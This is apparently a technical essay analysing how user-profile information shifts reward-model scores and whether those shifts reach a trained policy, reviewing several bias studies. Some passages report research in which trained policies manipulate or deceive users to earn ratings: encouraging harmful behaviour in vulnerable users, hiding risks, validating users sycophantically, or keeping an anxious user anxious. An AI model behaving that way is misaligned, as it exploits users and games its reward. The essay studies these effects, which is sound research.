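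Most of the differences between profiles are much less certain. Six profiles make 15 pairs for each reward model, or 45 in total. By the same approximation, the interval around a small gap extends about 0.25 in each direction, and 37 of the 45 gaps are smaller than that. Five of the eight larger gaps are in ArmoRM and involve the driven user. One of them, the 0.45 gap between the distressed and driven users, has an interval from about 0.20 to 0.70. The other three are in DeBERTa and involve the thrill-seeker. They range from 0.25 to 0.27, barely above that margin, and with 45 comparisons one or two might exceed it by chance.

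These intervals are probably too wide, because they ignore the pairing. Cousineau and Goulet-Pelletier (2021), in *A study of confidence intervals for Cohen’s dp in within-subject designs*, examine methods that take it into account. In these methods the uncertainty around a small *d* is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

so a high correlation makes the interval narrower. With a correlation of 0.9, the margin around a small gap would shrink from 0.25 to about 0.08. Skywork's largest gap between two profiles, 0.10, might then be real after all, though still tiny. Anyone with the individual scores could calculate the correlation and settle this.

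The intervals cover only the choice of questions, not the choice of card for each kind of user.

### Do d and eta squared agree?

If all seven conditions have the same standard deviation, the published *d* values are enough to work out eta squared for the full set of questions. The baseline counts as 0, and each profile's average is its *d*. The formula is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{n\sum_k (d_k - \bar d)^2}{n\sum_k (d_k - \bar d)^2 + 7(n-1)}$$

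where *n* is 127 and the sum runs over the seven conditions. For Skywork the squared deviations add up to 0.998. Multiplying by 127 gives 126.7, and 126.7 / (126.7 + 882) is about .13. The table sets the implied values beside the ones that Harry and colleagues report for each set of questions.

| | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by *d*, all 127 questions | 6% | 12% | 13% |
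| Reported, 77 opinion items | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Reported, 50 dilemmas | 22% | 60% | 38% |

The study's main text gives a range of 7% to 30%. The 7% is probably ArmoRM's overall share, because ArmoRM has the lowest share in both sets of questions. That is close to the 6% that the *d* values imply. The 30% is probably DeBERTa's, because DeBERTa has the highest share in both sets. If so, it is two and a half times what the *d* values imply.

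One possible explanation is that the card changes the spread of the scores as well as their average. When a treatment might do this, Lakens recommends dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation of the untreated condition, which gives an effect size known as Glass's Δ. If Harry and colleagues did so, the spread of DeBERTa's scores with a card would have to be about 45% of the baseline spread for its figures to be consistent. If they used the pooled standard deviation, it would have to be about a seventh, which is much less plausible. In either case, answers with high baseline scores would lose more points than answers with low ones.

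Another possible explanation, which doesn't require unequal spreads, is that DeBERTa scores opinion items and dilemmas very differently. Its reported shares for the two sets are 23% and 60%, yet the *d* values imply only 12% for the sets together. A large difference between the sets would widen the overall spread and make *d* smaller. If Harry and colleagues removed that difference before calculating the 30%, but not before calculating *d*, both results could be correct. DeBERTa's average scores for the two sets would need to be about 1.7 standard deviations apart, which is a lot, but possible for such different kinds of questions.

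The published results can't show which explanation is right, or whether there is a simple mistake. A table with the average and standard deviation for each condition would be enough to find out, and would need only 21 rows for the three models.

None of this affects the signs of the effect sizes, but it is a good reason not to compare their magnitudes across models. Skywork's −1.12 may be larger in absolute value than ArmoRM's +0.76 only because Skywork's scores for these 127 questions are closer together, not because it reacts more strongly to the distressed user.

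### Measures closer to training

A reward model's main job is to compare answers to the same prompt, so the spread of its scores among those answers is a more useful yardstick. Some recent methods already use it. *DARC* (2026), which covers choosing between candidate answers when several scorers disagree, notes that reward models can differ in both scale and offset. It subtracts the mean of a prompt's candidate scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation, which removes both *a* and *b*(*x*). *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does something similar for software-writing agents, because its Bradley-Terry scores do not form a shared scale across tasks. This method gives no extra reward when there is only one attempt to score, since there is nothing to compare it with.

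The same idea gives a better effect size for user context. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* and a card *c*, divide the score shift by *s*(*x*), the standard deviation of the baseline scores among several answers to that prompt:

$$\frac{r(x,c,y) - r(x,y)}{s(x)}$$

A value of −3 means that the card lowered the score by three times the typical difference between two answers. The measure has a clear meaning for training and doesn't depend on how varied the questions are, but it still includes the prompt offset.

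The flip rate leaves the offset out. It is the share of answer pairs whose order changes when the prompt includes the card. A pair flips if

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) \quad \text{and} \quad r(x,c,y_1) - r(x,c,y_2)$$

have opposite signs. An offset cancels within each difference, and the size of a point doesn't affect the sign. Flip rates are therefore comparable between reward models without any rescaling, provided that the models score the same pairs. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) converts scores into preferences of this kind to compare several models. It first rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this step can't change any of the preferences.

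The next example has three answers to one question and two different cards. The standard deviation of the baseline scores is 1.

| | Baseline | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Second answer | 10 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Third answer | 9 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average shift, in within-prompt standard deviations | | −3 | −3 |
| Pairs that flip | | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Both cards lower the average score by three points. Card A lowers every score by three, so the order stays the same. Card B lowers the first answer's score by four points and each of the others by two and a half, so the second answer now scores highest. Card B's shift consists of an offset of −3 and answer-specific shifts of −1, +0.5 and +0.5. Only the answer-specific part can change which answer the reward model scores highest.

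The flip rate needs its own baseline, the flip rate for a neutral card, because a reward model's decisions can change for many reasons. Ghazaryan and Dönmez added a plain instruction to complete the sentence to the prompts in their pronoun test. The instruction contained no information about a user, but it changed between 9% and 32% of the decisions, depending on the model. For Skywork, it also increased the share of pairs where the female version scored higher, from 27% to 39%. A profile card that flips 15% of pairs might therefore have no more effect than any other added text.

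The flip rate also depends on which pairs are chosen. Sentences that differ only in a pronoun are likely to have similar scores, so a small disturbance can reverse their order. A correct answer and an obviously wrong one would flip much less often. A low flip rate on easy pairs is weak evidence about close decisions, and a high one may not matter much if the pairs were nearly tied. Researchers should therefore report the baseline score gaps along with the flip rate, preferably in within-prompt standard deviations.

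Adding these measures to the original test would take little work. With four answers to each of the 127 questions, each reward model would produce 3,556 scores instead of 889, or 4,064 with a neutral card as an eighth condition. Each card would then have 762 pairs of answers whose ranking could flip.

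## What a score shift does to the model being trained

Harry and colleagues predict that a policy trained with Skywork's reward model will learn to deprioritize vulnerable users, because that model scores answers lower when the prompt describes such a user. Whether a lower score can have this effect depends on how training uses scores to update the policy.

### Why a prompt offset usually cancels

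Suppose a profile adds the same positive or negative number, *b*(*x*), to the score of every answer to a prompt *x*. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between two answers' scores.

The offset also has no effect on the best possible policy. RLHF usually aims for high scores while keeping the policy close to a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the combined goal as

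$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence, *D*, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets the cost of moving. The policy that achieves this goal gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

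Adding *b*(*x*) to every score multiplies the numerator by $e^{b(x)/\beta}$. It multiplies every term in the denominator by the same factor, which therefore cancels.

Real training approaches this optimum in steps and may stop well short of it. At each step the algorithm gives every sampled answer an advantage, a number that determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several answers to one prompt and compares them only with each other. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning methods for reasoning, gives the formula:

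$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Adding the same offset to every score in a group shifts the group's mean by that amount and doesn't change the standard deviation, so every advantage stays the same.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. If the shifts in Harry and colleagues' study changed the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, a policy trained to the optimum with Skywork or ArmoRM would treat distressed users as if there had been no shift.

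*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data, but that this does no harm if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. A prompt offset usually meets that condition. One of the paper's theorems also suggests that if annotators compared outcomes with different starting points, only a single constant shared by all starting points would remain unknown. In RLHF they compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt keeps its own unknown constant.

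The same freedom appears in the opposite calculation, which finds the reward that would turn one language model into another. The formula for that reward in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) includes a term for each prompt that can take any value.

### The same average shift, different policies

The next example has one prompt and two possible answers. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and β is 1.

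| | Score of first answer | Score of second answer | Optimal policy | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 2 | 1 | 73% / 27% | +1 / −1 |
| Profile, same order | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% / 27% | +1 / −1 |
| Profile, order reversed | −0.5 | 0.5 | 27% / 73% | −1 / +1 |

Either profile lowers the average score by 1.5 points. In the second row, this has no effect on the policy. In the third, the answer that the policy would otherwise give only about a quarter of the time becomes its more likely answer. If the first answer is better for this user, the user now gets the worse answer more often.

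For a card *c*, the shift in each answer's score can be written as the sum of a prompt offset and an answer-specific shift:

$$r(x,c,y) - r(x,y) = b + u(y)$$

Here *b* is the average shift over the answers that the policy might give, and *u*(*y*) is whatever remains for a particular answer. The exact split depends on which answers go into the average, but the difference between *u*(*y*₁) and *u*(*y*₂) does not. If the reference policy answers in the same way with and without the card, the optimal policy changes by

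$$\pi^*(y\mid x,c) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y\mid x)\, e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

The offset has dropped out, so even an offset of 100 points has no effect. The answer-specific shift remains, and a small β magnifies it. With β at 0.1, a 0.3-point difference between two answers' shifts multiplies the probability of one relative to the other by about 20.

Some answer-specific shifts affect training more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how errors in a reward affect training. How strongly training pushes an answer up or down depends on the answer's advantage multiplied by its current probability, so a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives has very little effect. The paper also proves that some errors help. For example, scoring a mediocre but likely answer too low can stop the policy from settling on it. The proofs cover a simplified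 policy with a single prompt, but they give a good reason to test the effect of user context on answers that the policy actually writes. A profile does the most harm when it raises the score of a poor answer that the policy already gives often.

### Identical answers under swapped prompts

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) measures both parts of a score shift. It concerns race and gender, not psychological profiles, and uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from the series that succeeded the Skywork model in Harry and colleagues' study.

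Demir and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the person was black or white, or female or male. For this test they used the 1,737 pairs that should get the same answer in both versions, such as a request for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored each answer under both versions. The researchers kept only answers with no racial or gendered words to swap, so the text was identical both times.

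| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain under the white or male prompt | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Comparisons in which that prompt gave the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Gain for answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Gain for answers written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

If the shift were a pure offset, the last two rows would be about the same. Their average, about 0.24 points for both race and gender, is a constant preference for the white or male prompt. Half the difference between them, 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, is an own-prompt bonus, which answers receive when scored with the version of the prompt they were written for.

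The constant preference in the first row cancels in GRPO, so it is no reason to expect the policy to serve white and male users better. The own-prompt bonus does affect training, because it changes the score gap between answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers, one written for the female prompt and one for the male prompt, score the same under the female prompt. Under the male prompt, the answer written for that prompt would score about 0.29 points higher on average. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this raises its chance of being preferred from 50% to 57%. The equivalent figure for race is 54%.

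These effects are small, but they may understate the part of the shift that depends on the answer. The bonus captures only differences between the two groups of answers, so it misses differences among answers to the same prompt. The average absolute shift was 0.51 points for race and 0.44 for gender, about twice the constant preference. Some of that variation must come from offsets that differ between prompts, and some may come from individual answers, but the published averages don't separate the two.

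### What GRPO did to the policy

Demir and colleagues also trained a policy, which Harry and colleagues did not do. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts chosen so that no conversation mentioned a person. The resulting policy had very little demographic bias but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, using the Skywork reward model and pairs of prompts that should get the same answer.

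The policy's reward rose on separate prompts that mentioned no demographics, but its results on the bias measures got worse. Among the five training methods in the study, ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, which tests whether changing a person's race or gender alters yes-or-no decisions. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment.

Three language models judged whether the advice, tone and assumptions about the user's abilities in the policy's open-ended answers would stay the same for a user from another group, and whether the answers commented on demographics without being asked. Scores fell on all four criteria. The worst answers often combined stereotypes and unprompted remarks about the user's race or gender with changes to the advice.

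A further test shows that this was more than an offset. Demir and colleagues took answers written for each group, swapped any racial or gendered words to match a single prompt, and scored both sets under that prompt, so that both had the same offset. Before training, the two sets scored nearly the same. After GRPO, the answers written for the group in the prompt scored higher than those written for the other group, so the policy had learned to tailor its answers to the reward model's preferences.

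The experiment can't show how much of this came from the own-prompt bonus, because it had no comparison run with a reward model that ignores demographics. Training a policy to write fuller answers might produce some differences between groups even with such a reward model. But four modified training objectives reached a similar reward with less bias, so better answers didn't require all the bias that ordinary GRPO produced. All four still ended with more bias than the starting policy.

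The results partly support Harry and colleagues' worry. A reward model's response to user information can make a policy treat people differently, even when the training method removes offsets. But a low average score for a group didn't cause this, and these bias measures don't show that the lower-scoring groups got worse answers.

### When an offset reaches the policy

The shift cancels out when training compares answers to the same prompt, but it may not if the training method compares scores across prompts or changes the scores before comparing them.

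**Normalizing across a batch.** *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that can work with a single answer per prompt. It subtracts the average of the whole training batch, typically a thousand or more answers, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The next example has a batch of four prompts with one answer each. Adding a profile card to the last two prompts lowers their answers' scores by three points.

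| | Score without cards | Advantage | Score with two cards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, good answer | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1.26 |
| Prompt 2, mediocre answer | 1 | −1 | 1 | +0.63 |
| Prompt 3, good answer | 2 | +1 | −1 (card) | −0.63 |
| Prompt 4, mediocre answer | 1 | −1 | −2 (card) | −1.26 |

This step now makes the mediocre answer to prompt 2 more likely and the good answer to prompt 3 less likely. That looks like the effect Harry and colleagues predict, but over many samples it largely averages out. The offset pushes down whichever answer the policy happens to give, and the expected sum of these pushes is zero because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1:

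$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 0$$

The offset thus adds noise rather than consistently favoring worse answers. The noise could still matter, since a policy might see each prompt only a few times. The policy might learn more slowly when a profile is present, which would disadvantage users with profiles even if the reward model ranked every answer correctly.

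Hu and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary offsets do little damage. They trained a policy on 20,000 varied prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scores would have had no common zero across prompts. Their method scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark with one answer per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. They did not test a mix of prompts with and without user profiles, where the offsets could be larger and would always affect the same kind of user.

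Hu and colleagues also offer a version that subtracts each prompt's average before normalizing across the batch, which removes the offset. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the formulas for both versions. PPO handles offsets less directly, by training a second network, the critic, to predict the policy's expected score and calculating advantages relative to that prediction. The critic can learn to predict scores three points lower for prompts that include a profile, but until it does, part of the offset remains.

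**Fixed cutoffs.** Developers who filter training data with a reward model may keep only answers above a certain score. With a cutoff of zero, answers that score 2 and 1 would both stay. An offset of −3 would remove both, although one is still better than the other. If this happened for every distressed user, the policy would have few examples of how to help such people. An upward offset would let poor answers through. Of the ways an offset can reach the policy, this seems closest to what Harry and colleagues have in mind. Keeping the best answer to each prompt would avoid the problem.

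Direct feedback from users raises a similar problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained policies on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It used a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers individually labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. If some users rarely give a thumbs-up, most of the answers they receive will count as bad examples, regardless of quality.

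Some developers clip rewards at a minimum value. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in conversations with simulated users, and the reward was the user's final emotion score divided by 100, with anything below zero counted as zero. If an offset lowers two answers' scores from 2 and 1 to −1 and −2, both rewards become zero, and GRPO can't learn that the first answer was better. PPO and GRPO also use clipping to limit how far one update can change an answer's probability, but that clipping doesn't change the scores.

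In a conversation with several turns, the policy's early answers influence what the user writes next, and so which prompts the reward model reads later. Training can then reinforce answers that lead the user toward prompts with a higher prompt offset.

Suppose a user is anxious and the policy can either reassure them, which scores 1, or give a vague reply that leaves them anxious, which scores 0.5. The policy's next answer scores 1 in both cases, but the reward model adds 0.8 if the user still sounds anxious. If training adds up the scores from both turns, reassurance earns 2 points and the vague reply earns 2.3. The policy would learn to keep the user anxious, even though the reward model scores the better answer higher at every turn.

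ArmoRM's shifts are in the direction that would create this incentive. Skywork's negative shifts would reward the policy for getting users to stop sounding distressed. The policy could do that by helping them, but also by steering them away from the subject.

Skalse and colleagues' analysis explains why this offset no longer cancels. A bonus that depends on the state of the conversation is harmless if it takes the form

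$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the current state, *s′* is the next one and γ discounts later rewards. The policy gains a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so over the whole conversation only the starting state makes a difference. A reward model that adds 0.8 every time the user sounds anxious never takes the bonus back.

In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated later answers higher. The policy learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but the experiment shows that a policy can learn to change users' behavior to get better ratings later.

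### Changes of scale

User context could also stretch or compress the score differences between answers. This keeps the answers in the same order but, unlike an offset, can change the optimal policy. Doubling every score for a prompt has the same effect as halving β. In the two-answer example, the policy would change from 73/27 to 88/12. Halving the scores would change it to 62/38, so the user would get the worse answer more often even though the reward model still ranked the answers correctly.

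GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores, because the formula divides by each group's standard deviation. In the example, they are +1 and −1 whether the two scores differ by one point or by a hundredth of a point. But if a profile makes all the answers score nearly the same, GRPO enlarges the remaining differences, which may be little more than noise. Hu and colleagues warn that near-identical scores can destabilize training. *Part I* describes the benefit of this division, which keeps the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse.

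*Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, notes that dividing by each group's standard deviation can give extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The developers normalized across small batches instead, but found no significant difference in performance. Their comparison covered reasoning tasks, not prompts about users.

Replacing scores with ranks also removes both offset and scale. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculate how often an answer outscores the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. An answer that outscores 80% of them gets a reward of 0.8, whatever the original scores were. A profile can change this reward only by changing the order of answers.

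| Method | Removes a prompt offset? | Removes a change of scale? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE++, one answer per prompt | No | No |
| REINFORCE++, prompt average subtracted first | Yes | No |
| PPO | As far as the critic has learned it | No |
| Ranks against reference answers | Yes | Yes |

If two answers swap order, none of these methods restores the original order. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO also tends to need more answers per prompt than other methods, because each advantage depends entirely on the other answers in the group.

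### Policies that can or cannot see the user's type

The effect of an answer-specific shift also depends on whether the policy's input includes the information that causes it. Suppose a quarter of users want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the rest want an honest opinion. The policy can give a validating answer or a candid one. The validating answer scores one point higher than the candid one for users who want validation, and one point lower for everyone else. As before, β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often.

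If the policy has information about what each user wants, it learns to validate 73% of those who want validation and 27% of those who want honesty. Without that information, it has to treat everyone alike, and the average score difference of −0.5 leads it to validate 38% of all users. The total amount of validation is about the same either way, but without the information, many more of the people who want honesty get validation instead.

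Williams and colleagues studied a case where the policy's input contained signs of how a user would rate it. In their therapy experiment, some simulated users gave a thumbs-up when the policy encouraged harmful behavior, such as drug use or violence. The text about these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the text about other users suggested independence. The policy, which started as a safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learned to encourage harmful behavior in the first group and behave normally with the rest, even when the first group made up only 2% of users.

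This policy served vulnerable people worse because their preferences were reversed. Most users rated the responsible answer higher, while vulnerable users gave the harmful answer the higher rating. If vulnerable users had just rated everything lower, their ratings would not have encouraged harmful behavior.

In a November 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in conversations with simulated users, and varied the share who privately wanted validation from 0% to 50%. They then gave the policy 1,000 Reddit posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong. The Reddit community had judged half of these people to be at fault.

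The original model sided with 34% of the at-fault authors, and training without validation-seekers left this almost unchanged. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised the rate by three to four points. The trained model also sided more often with blameless authors and remained about as good at telling the two groups apart, which means its threshold for siding with anyone had dropped.

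Asking the policy for honesty barely helped. Across the six main training runs, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault authors who asked the policy to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no such request.

When Zhang and colleagues stated the users' goals during training, the policy behaved much more like the one in Williams and colleagues' study. It sided with at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault users who had other goals. A small increase remained among users who asked for honesty. Both studies are limited by their use of simulated users and relatively small models, and Zhang and colleagues' results varied considerably between training runs.

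Harry and colleagues' profile cards are an example of the visible case if the policy reads them too. A developer might show the card to the reward model but not the policy, perhaps for privacy. The policy would then receive different scores for the same answer to questions that look identical to it, and could only learn a compromise. It couldn't use the card to target distressed users, but any change the card caused in the reward model's preferences would affect the policy's answers to all users.

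Hiding the card from the reward model may not be enough either, if the conversation reveals the same information. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a scorer that was given only the conversation, without the users' goals or emotion scores. The effect on people who asked for honesty was still about three quarters as large, probably because the users' replies showed what they wanted to hear.

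## What other tests show about groups of users

Harry and colleagues scored one answer per question, so their results don't show whether a profile card changes which answer a reward model prefers. Six other studies mainly test such preferences, in which a prompt offset cancels out. They cover race, gender, religion, dialect and political opinion across several dozen reward models. Few of these tests describe the user in the prompt. Most put the information about a group in the answer, or compare the reward model's choices with those of real people.

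### Identity statements in front of an answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), Kumar, He and colleagues tested how reward models react when an answer begins with a statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." They trained their own reward models from seven language models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Each reward model read two answers together and picked the better one.

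Their first measure uses two copies of the same answer, each with a different statement in front. The win rate is the share of cases in which the model prefers the copy with the first statement, and the win-rate deviation is

$$\omega(p_1,p_2) = \text{win rate}(p_1,p_2) - 0.5$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two statements. A model that ignores them would have a deviation of 0, and one that always prefers the first would have 0.5.

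The second measure, accuracy deviation, uses two different answers, one of which people preferred. It is the change in how often the model picks that answer when *p*₁ stands before it and *p*₂ before the other:

$$\alpha(p_1,p_2) = \text{accuracy}(p_1,p_2) - \text{accuracy}(\text{no statements})$$

One of the reward models, based on Llama 2 7B, was trained on data from a Reddit legal advice forum, with upvotes used as a proxy for human preferences. It scored an answer higher with "I am a woman." than without it in 98.8% of cases, and higher than with "I am a man." in 90.5%. Its accuracy without any such statements was 79%. The table shows how many percentage points the statements added to or subtracted from that accuracy.

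| Before the better answer | Nothing before the worse answer | "I am a man." before the worse answer | "I am a woman." before the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −3.7 | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | +1.6 | −0.4 | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | +9.0 | +5.8 | −0.1 |

The two measures can differ a lot. The model preferred an answer preceded by "I am a man." to the same answer without it in 93% of cases, but putting the statement before the worse answer lowered accuracy by less than four points. When the answers are the same, even a tiny preference can decide almost every case. Accuracy falls only if the preference is strong enough to outweigh a real difference between answers.

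When both answers began with the same statement, accuracy changed by less than half a point, including for statements about race. This setup is the closest the experiment comes to user context, which is also the same for both answers. Some individual choices may still have changed, with their effects on accuracy cancelling out.

The statements affected all seven reward models on the legal-advice data. The average win-rate deviation for gender ranged from 0.36 to 0.48, and the average accuracy deviation from 4 to 14 points. The accuracy averages include cases where the same statement came before both answers, so accuracy changed by more than these averages when the statements differed.

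Which statements the reward models preferred depended on the training data. Kumar and colleagues used four Reddit forums, and on all of them the reward models preferred "I am a woman." to both "I am a man." and no statement. For race, they usually ranked "I am black." first, then "I am hispanic.", "I am white." and no statement. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, they preferred no statement to either gender statement and ranked "I am black." last among the racial ones. The reward models agreed on these patterns even though the language models they started from had different preferences.

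In these tests, the statement describes whoever gives the answer, so a preference for legal advice from a woman doesn't show how the reward model would treat a woman asking for advice. The Anthropic answers also came from language models, and "I am a woman." is an odd way for a language model to begin an answer.

### Do reward models share stereotypes?

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that in their pronoun test, Skywork favored male versions of a sentence and Eurus favored female ones. They have since extended the test to 16 dedicated reward models, of which six lean male, four lean female and six show no clear preference.

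They also used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with possible next sentences. One context is "My professor is a Hispanic man". The stereotyped continuation is that he came to the country illegally, and the anti-stereotyped one is that he is a legal citizen. Of the 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred stereotypes about occupations. None significantly preferred the anti-stereotyped continuations in either category. On race, seven models preferred the stereotyped continuations and seven preferred the anti-stereotyped ones.

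The next table shows how often two of the models in Harry and colleagues' study scored the stereotyped sentence higher. The rates are converted from the published log-odds.

| Kind of stereotype | Skywork 8B (v0.2) | ArmoRM 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 64% | 67% |
| Occupation | 58% | 61% |
| Race | 43% | 46% |
| Religion | 40% | 46% |

Skywork and ArmoRM lean the same way in every category, although the religion results rest on only 78 pairs and could be chance. The two models shifted in opposite directions in Harry and colleagues' study, but evidently they can do that and still have similar preferences between answers. The similarity is not very surprising, since Skywork was trained mostly on ArmoRM's rankings.

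Averages can also hide these preferences. Skywork chose the stereotyped sentence 51% of the time across all four categories, which looks neutral only because its preferences on gender and occupation offset those on race and religion.

ArmoRM scored the female version higher in 51% of pronoun pairs, but in only 41% when the prompt included an instruction to complete the sentence. Changing only the batch size changed between 2% and 20% of pronoun decisions, depending on the model, and ArmoRM was among the models with the most changes. Its near-even split may therefore come from scores that are nearly tied.

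Older reward models disagree more. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven reward models, including the OpenAssistant DeBERTa model. One test asked questions such as who planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. DeBERTa and Beaver tended to choose the stereotyped answer, while two other OpenAssistant models tended to choose "unknown". On StereoSet, two models preferred stereotyped sentences, but DeBERTa, Beaver and one other chose about equally among stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and irrelevant ones.

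A model that often prefers an irrelevant sentence may interpret the text too poorly to have a consistent bias. *Misaligned by Reward*, the first version of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's paper, shows how much ability varied among the older models. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, DeBERTa preferred the safe one in 67% of pairs and Beaver in 14%. Some of the disagreement about stereotypes may therefore reflect differences in competence more than in values.

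### Answers in African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took prompts and answers from RewardBench, mostly in what they call White Mainstream English, and translated them into African American Language using a set of rules.

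All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better answer when the text was in African American Language. Accuracy fell by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

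Every model also gave the translated texts lower scores than the mainstream English originals, with Cohen's *d* ranging from 0.44 to 1.03. Mire and colleagues don't make clear whether the prompts were translated too. If they were, these values combine a prompt offset with a preference between answers.

The models no longer agreed when they scored texts written by people. Mire and colleagues collected social media posts and transcribed speech in African American Language, along with mainstream versions written by human translators. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no significant difference. Values of *d* ranged from +0.34 to −0.65.

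The rules can produce unnatural sentences, which a reward model might score lower for reasons unrelated to dialect. The human-written texts are more natural, but they are not answers to anything, so Mire and colleagues had to score them with an empty prompt. The rule-based texts are more like the text reward models are trained on. Still, the contrast between the two sets is a good reason not to treat the result from all 17 models as a general bias against the dialect.

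### Whose preferences do the scores match?

Other tests for bias compare a reward model's choices with those of different groups of people, without giving the model any information about the groups. A poor match means that the model's preferences are further from that group's. It doesn't show that the model lowers scores when a member of the group asks a question.

Elle did this with survey questions. The reward model scored each possible answer to a question, and a softmax function turned the scores into shares that add up to 1. Alignment with a group is then

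$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{D\big(P_{\text{model}}(q),\,P_{\text{group}}(q)\big)}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

where *Q* is the set of questions, *P* is the distribution of answers and *D* is the distance between two distributions. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

On PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from people around the world, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for an OpenAssistant model. The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. However, this measure depends on the scale of the scores, because larger gaps between scores produce more lopsided shares. If two reward models rank answers the same way, the one with the larger scale will seem more extreme and may match a divided population less well.

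The order of the groups was more consistent across reward models. Elle ranked 60 groups of Americans by how well each model matched their answers to opinion surveys. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. It was highest for groups defined by income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.8), and much lower for ethnicity (0.3) and US citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education.

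This consistency could come from a bias that the models share, but the measure may also contribute to it. A group whose members are evenly divided will be fairly close to any model that gives similar scores to all the options, so some of the consistency might come from how varied each group's opinions are.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used people's choices between actual answers. PRISM participants had rated several answers to each of their own prompts. The agreement rate for a group is the share of answer pairs that the reward model and the participant put in the same order. Agreement disparity is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates:

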